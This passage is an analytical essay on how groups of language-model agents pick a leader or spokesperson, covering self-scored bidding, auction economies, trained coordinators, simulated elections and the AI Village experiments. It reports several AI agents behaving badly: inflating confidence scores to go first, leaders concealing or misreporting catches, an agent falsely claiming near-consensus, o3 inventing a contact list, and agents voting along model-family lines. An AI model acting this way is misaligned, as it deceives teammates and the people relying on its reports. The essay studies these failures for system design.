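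When the user posts a question, all the agents simultaneously rate how valuable their own contribution would be on a scale from 0 to 10. The agent with the highest score answers first. The remaining agents then score themselves again given that answer, and each replies only if its score exceeds a threshold set for its role. This continues until no agent qualifies or all have replied. A request for the average of a column gets a single reply from the statistics agent, while a question about how research themes have changed may get a summary, a chart and a comment. Users can bypass the scoring by naming the agent they want.

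The winning agent speaks first, but Lee and colleagues deliberately keep each agent's reply separate and attributed, so no agent has to speak for the group. Their study with 24 participants compared the whole platform with ChatGPT, so it can't show how well the scores picked the right agent.

In a booking team, this would work well for "Do I have an aisle seat?", which the flight agent can answer best, but badly for "Are we still within budget?" If the flight and hotel agents have each kept to their own limit but the trip as a whole is over budget, either could still give itself a 9 and reply that everything is fine, because it has seen only its own part of the spending.

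An agent in Treadstone also loses nothing by giving itself a high score, so one that rates itself 9 on every question will nearly always go first. All five agents run on GPT-5.2, and if they exaggerate to the same degree, the ranking may be unaffected. That is less likely with agents from different companies, because one model's 8 may be equivalent to another's 6. Those companies might also gain from having their agents exaggerate. For example, a hotel chain's agent that always answers first can always recommend the chain's own hotels.

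Some evidence suggests that language models bid strategically when they gain from it. In the simulated labour market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the work by aggressively underbidding the others, while a Gemini model invested in training to build a reputation. A low price or a high confidence score is a poor guide to who would do the job best. Overconfidence does more damage where the winner also decides for the group. In the main experiments of *AgentFugue* (2026), agents search the web together as peers, and the team gives the answer of whichever agent reports the highest confidence.

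An obvious remedy is to make bids cost something. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, give each agent a stock of virtual money, a fixed bid and a condition for when it may act. At each step, the highest bidder among the eligible agents acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward:

W(winner) ← W(winner) − b + r

W(previous winner) ← W(previous winner) + b

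Here W is an agent's money, b is the winner's bid and r is the reward. The first winner pays the house. Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 3 and a checker bids 4, they act in that order, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 3, the solver pays 3 and receives 4, and the checker pays 4 and receives 10. If the answer is wrong, the checker loses 4 while the other two still gain 1 each. Over many tasks, the earlier agents should also lose money for bad work, because checkers that build on it go bankrupt and stop paying for it. Agents whose money falls below zero leave the group, and altered versions of them usually take their place.

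Every new agent overbids by design. Its bid starts just above the highest competing bid and never changes, so it wins the first auction it is eligible for and the group gets to try it out. An agent can't afford to keep overbidding for long unless it is useful.

*Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an account for Harvard's Kempner Institute, reports results for a group of agents built on a small Llama model. On a set of mathematics problems, the group's score rose from 15.9% to 57.0% after training in the best run, compared with 51.9% for a single agent with the same model and no restrictions. The average over runs was 43.9%, which is below the single agent's score. The groups were small, with 10 to 17 agents.

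Other auctions seem to cost little to run. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), a market of agents running on a small Gemini model closed 82% of the accuracy gap with a larger model on a news-research task, at about a tenth of the cost. *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025) has agents bid for the right to send a message, using a learned estimate of the message's value instead of the agent's own opinion.

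All this training needs a score at the end of each task. Scoring is easier for a mathematics problem, which has a correct answer, than for travel advice, because the traveller may not discover until the departure gate that the agent with the highest bid was wrong. These auctions also choose which agent acts or writes to the other agents, and none of them tests whether the winner gives a person a fair account of what the group found.

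### What a coordinator does for the work

Designers usually appoint the coordinator as spokesperson, so choosing a spokesperson often also means choosing how the group works. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with groups on the same computing budget, including groups under a coordinator and groups of peers that debate. The figures below are changes in average score relative to a single agent.

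| Task | With a coordinator | Among peers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The kind of task mattered far more than whether the group had a coordinator. Peers did better on three of the five tasks. Coordinators did best on financial analysis, but peers were close behind. Coordinators reduced some mistakes. Agents left out something already established in 8.3% of cases under a coordinator, 11.2% among peers and 24.1% when they worked in isolation. Contradictions were also least common under a coordinator and most common in isolation. But catching more mistakes didn't reliably lead to finishing more tasks, presumably because checking used up effort the agents needed for the work.

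The coordinator may not need to be the strongest model. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web-research task, strong subagents under a weak coordinator did better than the reverse in all three model families. That is only one task, though, and most of the models tested as coordinators in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) failed to keep delegating coherently over many steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 80% for the structure of its plans but completed only 30% of the tasks.

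A coordinator can also introduce failures of its own. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied records of seven multi-agent systems. They derived 14 kinds of failure from 150 records, with high agreement between human annotators, and then labelled more than 1,600 records. The failures fall into three categories: faults in the system's design, such as agents that depart from their role or have no rule for when to stop; breakdowns between agents, such as ignoring what another agent reported; and poor checking of results. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the shares were 42%, 37% and 21% in an earlier version with about 200 records. A coordinator could help with all three, but it can also ignore a report itself. The short connection in the booking team would count as a breakdown between agents if the coordinator never took in the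 objection, and as poor checking if it read the objection but didn't look up the walking time.

The list of failures changes when agents have different owners and keep their information private. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) drops three of the 14 kinds, including lost conversation history, because they require a shared process. It also adds new kinds, such as when the group never discovers something another agent can do. For example, a coordinator that hires a travel company's hotel agent may never learn that the agent can also change bookings for free.

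Results from 2026 mostly support the view that coordinators help with particular problems. In the simulated production runs of *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), peers and a single agent tied for the highest average success rate, at 93%. The coordinator did best on a conveyor-belt fault that no agent could diagnose from its own part of the factory, succeeding in every run. In the multiplayer action games of *ROAR* (2026), having one model control every character improved cooperation when the game waited for each move, but the advantage shrank when the game ran in real time and nearly disappeared at the fastest setting. In *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026), a single agent with everyone's information usually made better decisions than several agents that had to pool their information by talking, but on a task-allocation problem two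 of the models did worse as a single agent.

Unlike these experiments, Yang and Shi's included a customer, although a language model played the part. Only the coordinator agent talked to customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. A second agent had sole access to the records and could change them, and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi compared this team with a single agent in about 7,950 conversations, using six fairly small or inexpensive models. The customer had a single contact in both systems, so the comparison is about how the work was divided behind that contact.

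Kim and colleagues proposed a rule of thumb that extra agents help when a single agent solves fewer than about 45% of the tasks and hurt when it solves more. Yang and Shi found no benefit above or below that threshold. The team's success rate was on average 28 percentage points lower than the single agent's. Across 13 valid combinations of model and company, the team lost 12 times and tied once. The tie became a 10-point gain for the team when a different model played the customer, which suggests that such tests are fragile. In the two combinations where the rule most clearly predicted a gain, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its budget, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as much text. It didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the records, and it often ran out of budget or did nothing.

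This was partly due to how this particular team was built. The coordinator planned without a description of the records agent's tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written. Yang and Shi planned to fix this and repeat the experiment, but they didn't run the full repeat. A better-built team would probably lose by less. Still, a booking team could easily be built with the same flaw, where the coordinator promises changes it can't make itself and relies on an agent whose tools it doesn't know.

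### Training the coordinator

Most coordinators are general-purpose models not trained to coordinate. In *How to Train a Leader*, Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) trained a model to lead three small models that received no such training. Each of the three answers a question, then the leader reads their answers and reasoning and writes its own answer. The three revise their work in light of the leader's answer, and the cycle runs for five rounds. During training, the leader earned rewards for a correct final answer and for the right format, and it practised mainly on questions that the team often got wrong.

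Groups with an untrained leader did no better than groups without one. An untrained Qwen leader scored below the better of two leaderless debates on all three tests. Training changed this for Qwen, but less so for the other models. The table gives the trained leader's accuracy in percent, followed by that of the best competing method.

| Leader | MMLU (exam questions) | BBH (reasoning puzzles) | MATH (competition mathematics) |
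|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 78.2 / 77.1 | 88.2 / 82.8 | 76.2 / 72.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 75.0 / 78.6 | 81.3 / 78.5 | 69.7 / 70.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 74.1 / 77.1 | 77.1 / 78.5 | 72.0 / 69.2 |

The Gemma leader lost clearly on exam questions to a trained pair of models in which one criticises the other, and it lost narrowly on mathematics. The Llama leader lost on exam questions and puzzles to plain debate among the same three untrained models. Estornell and colleagues suggest that a leader needs to be good at reasoning to begin with. These are small models from 2024, and much larger ones may need less training to lead, or gain less from having a team.

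Much of Qwen's gain came from getting better at answering the questions on its own. The trained leader scored 75.7%, 85.5% and 72.9% alone, so the team added only about three points on each test. The trained leader also beat a leader that could only pick one of the three agents' answers, and it did comparatively well when few or none of the agents were right. Letting a leader overrule its team therefore helps accuracy.

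The freedom to discard the agents' views is less welcome in a spokesperson. The training rewarded the leader for a correct answer, whether it reported all three agents' views faithfully or discarded them.

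## Choosing a leader by vote

The other agents have no say when a builder appoints a coordinator, a deputy succeeds it, or the highest bidder gets to speak next. Raft's members do vote, but they vote for the first acceptable candidate that requests their vote rather than the one they think would lead best. A vote on who would lead best could provide information about the candidates' merit, give the leader a form of consent from the group, and let the group remove a bad leader.

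Builders choose a coordinator before the team has done any work, while the other agents see how it behaves on the job. A reviewing agent whose objections keep disappearing from the final plan has evidence about the coordinator that the builder may never look at. But voters may not see everything the coordinator does. In the booking team, the reviewing agents know something about how the coordinator divides the work but nothing about what it writes to the traveller, so they have little basis for judging it as a spokesperson.

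Consent matters because, in Pettit's account, a spokesperson for a human group gets authority from the members' acceptance. An agent that takes part in an election comes closer to accepting its leader than one that starts work under an existing coordinator. It isn't clear how much taking part counts if the agent votes only because its instructions require it.

Followers can replace the leader if they can hold another election. This would supply the penalty that, in Mansbridge's terms, most current teams lack.

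### A fishing village with elections

In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested elections in a simulation named AgentElect. Eight agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then multiply by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the 100-ton limit. A run lasts six months but ends early if the stock falls below about 5 tons.

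The largest equal catch that lets the lake fill up again is

ψ = (Sρ − M) / (kρ)

where S is the current stock, ρ the growth factor, M the lake's capacity and k the number of agents. With a full lake and the average growth factor of 2, this gives (200 − 100) / 16, or 6.25 tons each. An agent that takes 20 tons keeps the whole gain and shares the loss with everyone else, which makes the lake a standard example of a shared-resource problem.

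Four of the eight agents stand for election and the other four vote. The candidates differ in how they weigh their own reward against the group's. Faulkner and colleagues express this balance as an angle, using a measure from psychology called social value orientation. An altruistic candidate (57 to 90 degrees) gives up its own catch for the others. A prosocial one (22 to 57) aims for everyone to do well, including itself. An individualistic one (−12 to 22) aims only for a good catch of its own, and a competitive one (−45 to −12) also aims for the others to catch less.

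At the start of each month, every candidate writes an agenda setting out its principles, its quotas and how it would enforce them. The voters read the agendas in random order and cast one vote each. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and ties are broken at random. All the agents then fish, but nothing forces them to respect the winner's quota.

After the catch, only the leader sees how much each agent took and how much is left. It writes a harvest report from these figures for the group to discuss. A leader can therefore hide its own overfishing at least until later months, when the other agents get the earlier figures. The instructions required all the agents to be honest in half the runs and allowed them to conceal and manipulate information in the other half.

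Faulkner and colleagues report that, across 640 runs, groups with elected leaders caught 55.4% more fish than groups without leaders and survived 128.6% longer. Averaging their eight sets of results with equal weight gives smaller gains of about 43% and 58%. The gains also varied widely. Among groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents allowed to deceive, those with elections caught only 5% more than those without leaders and survived no longer. Among Gemini 2.5 Flash agents told to be honest, elections nearly doubled the catch but did not lengthen survival.

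Elections raised the catch by 16.7% and survival by 35.5% compared with having one fixed leader. But the average for fixed leaders includes competitive ones, whose groups emptied the lake in the first month in nearly every run. The table gives the average total catch in tons, where 100 usually means the agents took everything at once.

| Model, group size and instructions | Elected leader | Fixed prosocial leader | All fixed leaders | No leader |
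|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 179 | 221 | 167 | 118 |
| GPT-4o, 8, may deceive | 168 | 197 | 153 | 118 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 178 | 173 | 151 | 153 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, may deceive | 133 | 166 | 122 | 127 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 213 | 224 | 190 | 114 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, may deceive | 206 | 211 | 166 | 129 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 161 | 173 | 131 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, may deceive | 134 | 135 | 118 | 100 |

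A fixed prosocial leader did better than elections in seven of the eight rows, though several of the differences are well within the margin of error. So a builder who knows which candidate is prosocial may as well appoint it. Elections help a builder who doesn't know, because with elections the group is unlikely to end up with a competitive leader.

Comparing elected leaders with fixed ones is not quite fair to elections, because a fixed leader leads seven ordinary agents, while an elected leader's group includes three defeated candidates who keep fishing. In the GPT-4o runs with honest instructions and one candidate of each kind, the competitive candidate took an average of 11.5 tons a month and the altruistic one 4.7. The leaderless groups had no agenda, so some of the gain over them may come from having a written quota to follow, whoever wrote it.

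### Who wins, and how hard the choice was

Prosocial and altruistic candidates won most of the elections, and competitive ones often got no votes. GPT-4o agents favoured altruists, and GPT-4.1 agents favoured prosocial candidates. Individualists came close only with Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly when the instructions allowed deception. Groups that gave more votes to the better candidates also tended to keep their lake alive.

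The vote is weak evidence that the models judge merit well, because the selfish candidates announced the orientation their instructions told them to keep secret. One individualist, with explicit permission to manipulate, wrote in its public agenda that it would "Establish a quota system that appears fair but subtly favors me." The voters read this and chose another candidate. Permission to deceive didn't make selfish leaders sound more cooperative. In the runs with fixed leaders, a judging model classed 36% of the competitive leaders' statements as cooperative whether or not they were allowed to deceive, compared with 71% and 72% for prosocial leaders. Only the altruistic leaders changed clearly, falling from 74% to 64% when they were allowed to deceive. The experiment shows that these models prefer a fair agenda to an openly greedy one. It doesn't show much about whether they would notice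 a greedy candidate with a fair agenda, which is the case a builder should worry about.

Defeated candidates still took part in discussion, and the agents referred to them about as often as to the winners. In one transcript, an altruistic leader proposed a quota of 4.1 tons. The individualist, which had caught 20 tons the month before, asked for 6. Four other agents repeated its suggestion in nearly the same words, and the group settled on 5.5.

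No people take part in AgentElect. A good leader there proposes sensible quotas and takes few fish, but a modest, fair-minded spokesperson can still describe its team's findings badly. The leader's harvest report comes closest to a spokesperson's job, but its readers are other agents, and Faulkner and colleagues measured the state of the lake rather than the accuracy of the reports. In one example, a competitive leader correctly listed catches totaling 144 tons from a lake of 100, then assured the group that 56 tons remained. In its calculation, it had let the fish multiply before subtracting the catch. Faulkner and colleagues read this as deliberate deception, though an altruistic leader with nothing to hide also muddled the arithmetic in its report.

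The voters also had a stake in the result because they lost their income if the lake was ruined, whereas the reviewing agents in a booking team lose nothing if the traveller misses the plane.

### Voting for your own kind

The election in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* is closer to choosing a spokesperson. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) told groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect one representative. It would be their only direct channel to humans, speaking for the group and passing on people's orders. The agents ran on three, four or five families of fairly small models that anyone can download, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen.

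In every round, each agent votes for one agent, possibly itself, and sends a message containing its vote to two others of its choice. Agents see only the messages addressed to them. A candidate wins with at least three quarters of the votes, which means 7 out of 9, 9 out of 12 or 19 out of 25. If nobody wins within 20 rounds, the election fails. The agents have no personas or private goals, and they gain nothing if a member of their own family wins.

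Del Giudice and colleagues varied only the labels showing each agent's model family. Some groups had no information about which model anyone ran on. Others saw everyone's true family, including their own. A third set saw shuffled labels, so that, for example, an agent running on Qwen read that it was a GPT agent.

To find out whether voting followed the labels, the researchers recorded how often an agent that received a colleague's vote cast the same vote in the next round. A standard algorithm then grouped agents that tended to follow one another into clusters. The match between clusters and labels is near 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they coincide. The ranges below cover groups with equal and unequal family sizes. Where agents saw no labels, the clusters are compared with the agents' true families.

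| Agents | Labels shown | Match with labels | Successful elections | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None | 0.05–0.08 | 100% | 6.9 |
| 9 | True | 0.43–0.53 | 96% | 9.8 |
| 9 | Shuffled | 0.33–0.35 | 97% | 8.3 |
| 12 | None | 0.03–0.06 | 99% | 7.2 |
| 12 | True | 0.30–0.31 | 86% | 10.5 |
| 12 | Shuffled | 0.18–0.23 | 96% | 8.8 |
| 25 | None | 0.02–0.03 | 99% | 7.9 |
| 25 | True | 0.24–0.28 | 84% | 10.9 |
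| 25 | Shuffled | 0.21–0.24 | 85% | 11.0 |

Votes followed the labels moderately, well short of a party-line vote. They followed the labels the agents saw rather than the models the agents ran on. With shuffled labels, the match between votes and true model families was only 0.04 to 0.18. Agents also formed blocs around meaningless colour labels such as teal and coral, so the reputations of the model families can't be the whole explanation.

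The messages read like coalition politics. More than half of them named a model family when the agents had labels, compared with none when they didn't. One Qwen model, told it was GPT, switched its vote, explaining that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence." Another Qwen model, labelled Nemotron, campaigned as the neutral candidate who could unite the other two camps.

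The agents probably voted by shared label partly because the candidates had no agendas and no record, which made a label as reasonable a way to choose as any. But labels also swayed votes when the agents had evidence of merit. Del Giudice and colleagues repeated the election with 198 graduate-level science questions, where the agents exchanged answers and the elected leader's answer counted as the group's. True labels lowered the share of correct group answers from 82% to 75% with nine agents, and from 72% to 64% with twelve. In one run, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, saying that Qwen models are usually reliable. It later adopted the wrong answer itself, and its candidate won with seven of the nine votes.

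A builder can avoid most of this by not showing agents one another's model names. Del Giudice and colleagues suggest showing agents only descriptions of what the other agents can do, while the system keeps the names for its own records. In the booking team, a label such as "has access to airport maps" would give voters a reason to trust the third reviewing agent about the short connection, whereas a model's name would mostly prompt them to take sides. It is unknown how far the effect extends to larger models. The game also ends as soon as a candidate wins, so no elected representative spoke to a person.

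### The AI Village elects a leader

On 5 January 2026, the organisers of the AI Village told its agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary in AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, which carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies.

According to the summary, several agents immediately proposed voting procedures, and GPT-5 drew up a timetable with an online ballot form, but the form never appeared. Nearly an hour after the deadline, the agents switched to approval voting in the group chat, with each voter free to approve any number of candidates. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tied with nine approvals each. DeepSeek-V3.2 then won a runoff with seven votes, while the other two received one and none, and chose to have the Village build a work of interactive fiction.

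The tie is more informative than the runoff. The agents cast eight votes in the runoff and nine in a later election, so nearly every voter must have approved all three candidates. Approval votes show which candidates voters think are better only if voters withhold approval from someone, and these voters apparently preferred to be agreeable. The summary doesn't include reasons for DeepSeek-V3.2's lopsided win. The agents may have voted on its merits or followed whoever voted first in the chat.

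DeepSeek-V3.2 worked only with text, so it couldn't upload files through a website. At the end of the week, this left the finished archive of the group's second project stuck on its machine. It tried to paste the archive into the chat in twelve pieces, but the chat cut off the first one. A builder choosing a coordinator would probably have checked for this limitation.

The Village's agents seem to have accepted their leader in practice, since they spent the week on the project it chose. But GPT-5.1 largely decided when the leader would face another vote. On the second day, the agents still had on-screen instructions to elect a leader, and GPT-5.1 ruled that the term lasted a week. When they voted again on 9 January, DeepSeek-V3.2 won by nine votes to none, with even Gemini 2.5 Pro voting for it.

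### The AI Village trains a leader

A few months later, the organisers asked some of the agents to make their own leader rather than elect one of themselves. The agents would do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the desired behaviour. AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, published in July 2026, describes what happened in late May and early June.

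Four agents began the work. GPT-5.5 described the leader as a manager that hands out tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed training a very small model, and Gemini 3.5 Flash suggested a larger one that would perform better. Opus 4.7 ignored this suggestion and took GPT-5.5's silence as agreement. It then told the fourth agent, Kimi K2.6, that the group was close to consensus if Kimi had no objection, and Kimi had none.

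At that point one agent was in favour, one had proposed something else and one had not spoken. The report of near-consensus was false, but it led to the agreement it described, because Kimi was responding to a group view that didn't exist. A vote would have exposed the disagreement. Opus 4.7 had just written ten training examples, one of which was about how a leader should avoid forcing a consensus.

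The agents' training sets started at 35 examples and never exceeded 89, though even simple behaviour usually takes hundreds or thousands. The agents voted on which version to install, and an AI-written summary by AI Digest describes a "reluctant unanimous vote" for the tenth, which had the best test scores. Once installed, it typed out the commands for its tools as chat messages instead of using the tools. All the voters had relied on the same tests, which didn't resemble the job, so their agreement gave no evidence beyond the test scores that the version would work.

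The organisers stepped in and told the agents to train the most capable model available, which was Kimi K2.6 itself. The agents instructed Kimi to act as an ideal leader, collected its answers, and trained a copy on 22 of them. The organisers compare the result to a style guide, because 22 examples might teach a model a tone but not a new ability.

This leader ran the group from 1 to 5 June. It chose to build a dashboard of statistics about the Village, gave every agent a part of the work, and kept issuing orders. One order from the last day, quoted in AI Digest's summary, was "NO pausing, NO searching, NO standing by." The dashboard worked. The followers could have voted the leader out at any time, but the leader's own notes, in AI Digest's *Fine-Tuned Leader* (2026), record that nobody called a replacement vote.

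### Does the power to remove a leader make it accountable?

It is tempting to think that a leader whose followers can remove it is accountable to them. The argument depends on four premises:

- The followers can find out what the leader did.
- They judge the leader by what it did.
- If they judge it badly, they vote it out.
- The leader has a reason to avoid this.

**Finding out what the leader did.** Followers can check a leader's work most easily when it is in plain view, as with the dashboard, which every follower could run. Checking is harder when the leader controls the information, as the leader in AgentElect does until the figures come out. Agents also tend to believe one another. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* recounts how OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and convinced the other agents that it was real, and the Village lost eight hours as a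 result. The same review found 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to make something up and then did so. Followers can't rely on memory either, because they work from notes. Kozobarich quotes DeepSeek-V3.2, the leader from January, on reading its own notes: "I will trust that the bullet points capture the truth." A builder can do much to help by giving followers a complete log of the leader's messages and actions, written by ordinary software.

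Del Giudice and colleagues ran a second game that bears on whether agents would judge a leader by what it did. In this game, agents had to vote one another out. Each round, every agent named a colleague to remove, and removing one required about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeded if it got small enough in time. Labels mattered even more here than in the elections, with a match of 0.55 to 0.76 between clusters and true labels. With twelve agents, success fell from 83% without labels to 50% with them. One agent proposed a target because removing it would cut the GPT faction from three members to two. These agents had to remove somebody and had no misconduct to consider, so they might do better if they had a leader's actual record to judge. Still, a leader from the largest family could probably survive some bad behaviour if its followers knew which family it came from.

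**Voting a bad leader out.** The organisers of the AI Village suggest that the agents didn't vote their leader out because it drove them too hard to let them stop and reflect, and because they prefer consensus. Lack of time is a doubtful explanation, since Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly paused despite the orders, and on the last day the leader ran out of credits and stopped working. The others spent that time on more reviews and testing until it came back. They may also have been satisfied, since they had a working dashboard and praised the leader to the end. It is also possible that they were too timid to remove it or never thought of doing so.

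In the Village, someone had to call for a vote, and agents that shy away from open disagreement seem unlikely to do that. AgentElect avoids this problem by holding an election every month, whether or not anyone is unhappy. But none of its groups elected a leader once and then kept it, so the results can't separate the benefit of being able to replace a leader from the benefit of choosing a decent one at the start.

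**An AI leader may have little reason to avoid removal.** A politician who loses an election loses a salary, a position and some pride, whereas a leader voted out in AgentElect loses the right to set the quota and write the report but goes on fishing as before. The Village's trained leader had learned a tone from 22 examples, and it is hard to see what it would have lost by being replaced. Replacing a faulty leader can still be useful without any deterrent effect, provided that the replacement is different. A new coordinator that runs on the same model with the same instructions will probably make the same mistakes.

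If the leader does care about staying in office, it has a reason to make its record look good, which creates a different problem for the argument. Faulkner and colleagues point out that their leaders could misreport the harvest for this purpose. The stronger the deterrent, the less the followers can rely on the leader's own account. The two premises can both hold only if the followers get their information from somewhere else.

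Even if all four premises held, the leader would be accountable to its followers, who don't include the person it speaks to. If the reviewing agents could vote out the booking team's coordinator after every trip, they might still re-elect one that never overruled them or questioned their work, even while its travellers kept missing connections. In the Village, the organisers rejected the small leader that the agents had unanimously chosen. A traveller could also overrule the agents' choice, but only if the traveller could dismiss the coordinator without the votes of the agents working under it.

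## One voice or several: how people respond

A group of agents can have a leader and still let its other members talk to people. If the booking team has a single spokesperson, the coordinator might write that the team recommends the flight but has some doubt about the connection. If every agent speaks, the traveller reads two approvals and an objection, each labelled with the name of the agent that wrote it. A builder can also have one agent speak for the group but say which agent holds which view, as in "The agent that checked the airport maps thinks you'll miss the second flight. The other two didn't look at the maps."

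These messages could all be based on the same findings. The coordinator's message is quicker to read, but a traveller who can talk to the objecting agent can ask it how far apart the gates are. Researchers first tested how people respond to such differences in experiments with robots, well before groups of language-model agents were common.

### A spokesperson for ten drones

In *Human swarm interaction using plays, audibles, and a virtual spokesperson*, Chaffey, Artstein and colleagues (2020) asked people to evacuate a simulated town ahead of a wildfire. Each participant had ten drones, one rescue vehicle, a live map, and a virtual spokesperson on a second screen. The spokesperson relayed participants' spoken orders and reported events such as a drone finding somebody. An order could be as broad as searching an area, which the drones would then divide among themselves. The spokesperson also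 gave advice, asked for approval to act, and could talk to residents itself.

The town had five individuals or small groups to save, and they needed different handling. One couple would leave after a warning from either the participant or the spokesperson. A man who didn't want to abandon his work would leave only if the participant persuaded him, and a stranded driver with elderly patients needed the vehicle. Doing well therefore depended partly on deciding what to leave to the spokesperson.

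Of the 31 people recruited, 29 completed both trials. They saved an average of 2.1 out of 5 people in the first trial and 3.0 in the second. Those who asked the spokesperson for advice generally did better, while those who tried to direct the drones one by one were too slow. Five participants sent the vehicle to everybody, which worked only for the two who also consulted the spokesperson. One participant chatted with the spokesperson at length, ignored its advice and saved nobody in either trial.

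Every participant had a spokesperson in both trials, so the study can't show whether having one helped. The rise from 2.1 to 3.0 shows that people got better with practice. The link between taking advice and saving lives comes from the experimenters' notes, and people who think to ask for advice may already be better at this kind of task. A spokesperson is also supposed to reduce workload, but the published analysis leaves out the workload questionnaires that participants filled in.

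The spokesperson also relied on two hidden human operators, who listened to the participant. One entered the participant's orders into the simulation, and the other chose the spokesperson's lines from a panel of buttons or typed new ones. The study therefore shows how people use a spokesperson that understands speech about as well as a person does.

### Talking aloud and being spoken for

Chaffey and colleagues' participants couldn't hear what passed between the spokesperson and the drones. *From One to Another* (Tan, Reig and colleagues, 2019) tested whether hearing such exchanges matters. A receptionist robot took a visitor's request and summoned a mobile robot, which could only beep, to lead the way. For 12 of the 36 participants, the receptionist didn't mention passing on the details; for another 12, it said it had sent them; and for the remaining 12, it recited the request aloud to the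 mobile robot.

Participants liked the receptionist more when it recited the request than when it stayed silent (6.6 versus 4.6 on a nine-point scale). They also judged the mobile robot more competent if the receptionist had recited or announced the handover. Their trust in the mobile robot didn't differ measurably, perhaps because it was already high.

The recital was purely for the visitor's benefit. The mobile robot got its directions by wireless signal and didn't need the spoken words. The receptionist also recited the visitor's preferred walking speed, which didn't affect the mobile robot's speed. A conversation between machines can therefore improve people's impressions even when it doesn't match what the machines exchange.

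Each participant also saw the receptionist treat the mobile robot in three ways: speaking to the visitor on its behalf, giving it plain orders, and addressing it politely. Of the 36 participants, 24 most wanted to follow the robot that the receptionist had addressed politely, and 20 least liked the one it had spoken for. So a spokesperson may make the agents it speaks for less appealing. This hardly matters for a flight agent that the traveller never meets, but it could matter if the traveller later has to deal with it directly.

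People have mixed feelings about robots that talk to one another at home. In *Towards Natural Language Environment*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 52 people clean a virtual apartment in groups of four, with one person playing the human and three playing robots. Some said afterwards that hearing robots talk would help them follow the work and step in. Others found the idea eerie or thought robots should exchange data silently. Participants also disagreed about whether robots should have distinct personalities.

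Many participants said they would rather assign the tasks themselves. But in the recordings, the robots led an average of 5.3 conversations per session about who would do what, while the human led 4.2. So what people say they want from a group of agents may not reliably predict how they will work with it. However, people played the robots in these sessions, and three quarters of those giving opinions had just done so. Neither study offered people a direct choice between one contact and several.

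### How many minds people see

In Bejarano, Reig and colleagues' *You Had Me at Hello* (2022), 166 people watched short animations of three robots introducing themselves at a help desk. The versions differed in which robots spoke, how they referred to themselves and one another, and whether they shared a name and voice. When describing who they thought they were dealing with, viewers tended to see separate minds if each robot had its own name and voice, and one mind with several bodies if the robots shared them. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how unified the group seemed, it scored 54 when names and voices were distinct and 80 when they were shared.

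When only one robot spoke and had a name, viewers seldom took it for a spokesperson. They described one robot as speaking for the others in about 5% of the relationships, as being in charge of them in 21%, and as owning them in 14%. A traveller who hears only from the coordinator may similarly assume that it can order any change, even if it can't overrule a hotel agent that belongs to another company. But the introductions were brief and no task followed, so people might revise their view after working with a group.

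The number of minds people see affects where they place their trust. Bejarano and colleagues build on a 2021 theory by Tom Williams and colleagues, which separates trust in a robot's body from trust in the identity that speaks through it. When a single program controls several robots that present themselves as individuals, people may trust one individual and distrust another, although the same program decides what both do.

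Software agents have no bodies, but a similar problem arises. Suppose the hotel agent invents a cancellation policy. A traveller who thinks of the agents as separate employees will probably stop trusting the hotel agent and keep trusting the flight agent. If both run on the same model, the flight agent may be just as likely to invent a policy. But if the fault lies in the hotel agent's instructions or its database, it would be a mistake to distrust the whole team.

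### Do several voices help people catch mistakes?

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured people's decisions, whereas the robot studies mostly measured impressions. They gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a person with a given profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made a first guess, read each adviser's prediction and reasons, and then decided. Each adviser was right on 35 of 50 test cases, but they didn't all get the same ones wrong.

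People made more accurate decisions with a small panel of advisers than with a single adviser, but larger panels brought no further gain. When the advisers largely agreed, people relied on them too much. One dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. These results mildly support showing the traveller the third reviewing agent's objection, though perhaps not the views of ten agents. The advisers were simple decision trees with explanations written by GPT-4o, so the best panel size could well differ for language-model agents.

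One dissenting agent may not be enough if the other agrees with the person. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players competed in teams, each with two AI agents. On some questions, the players first settled on their own answer, then saw the agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer.

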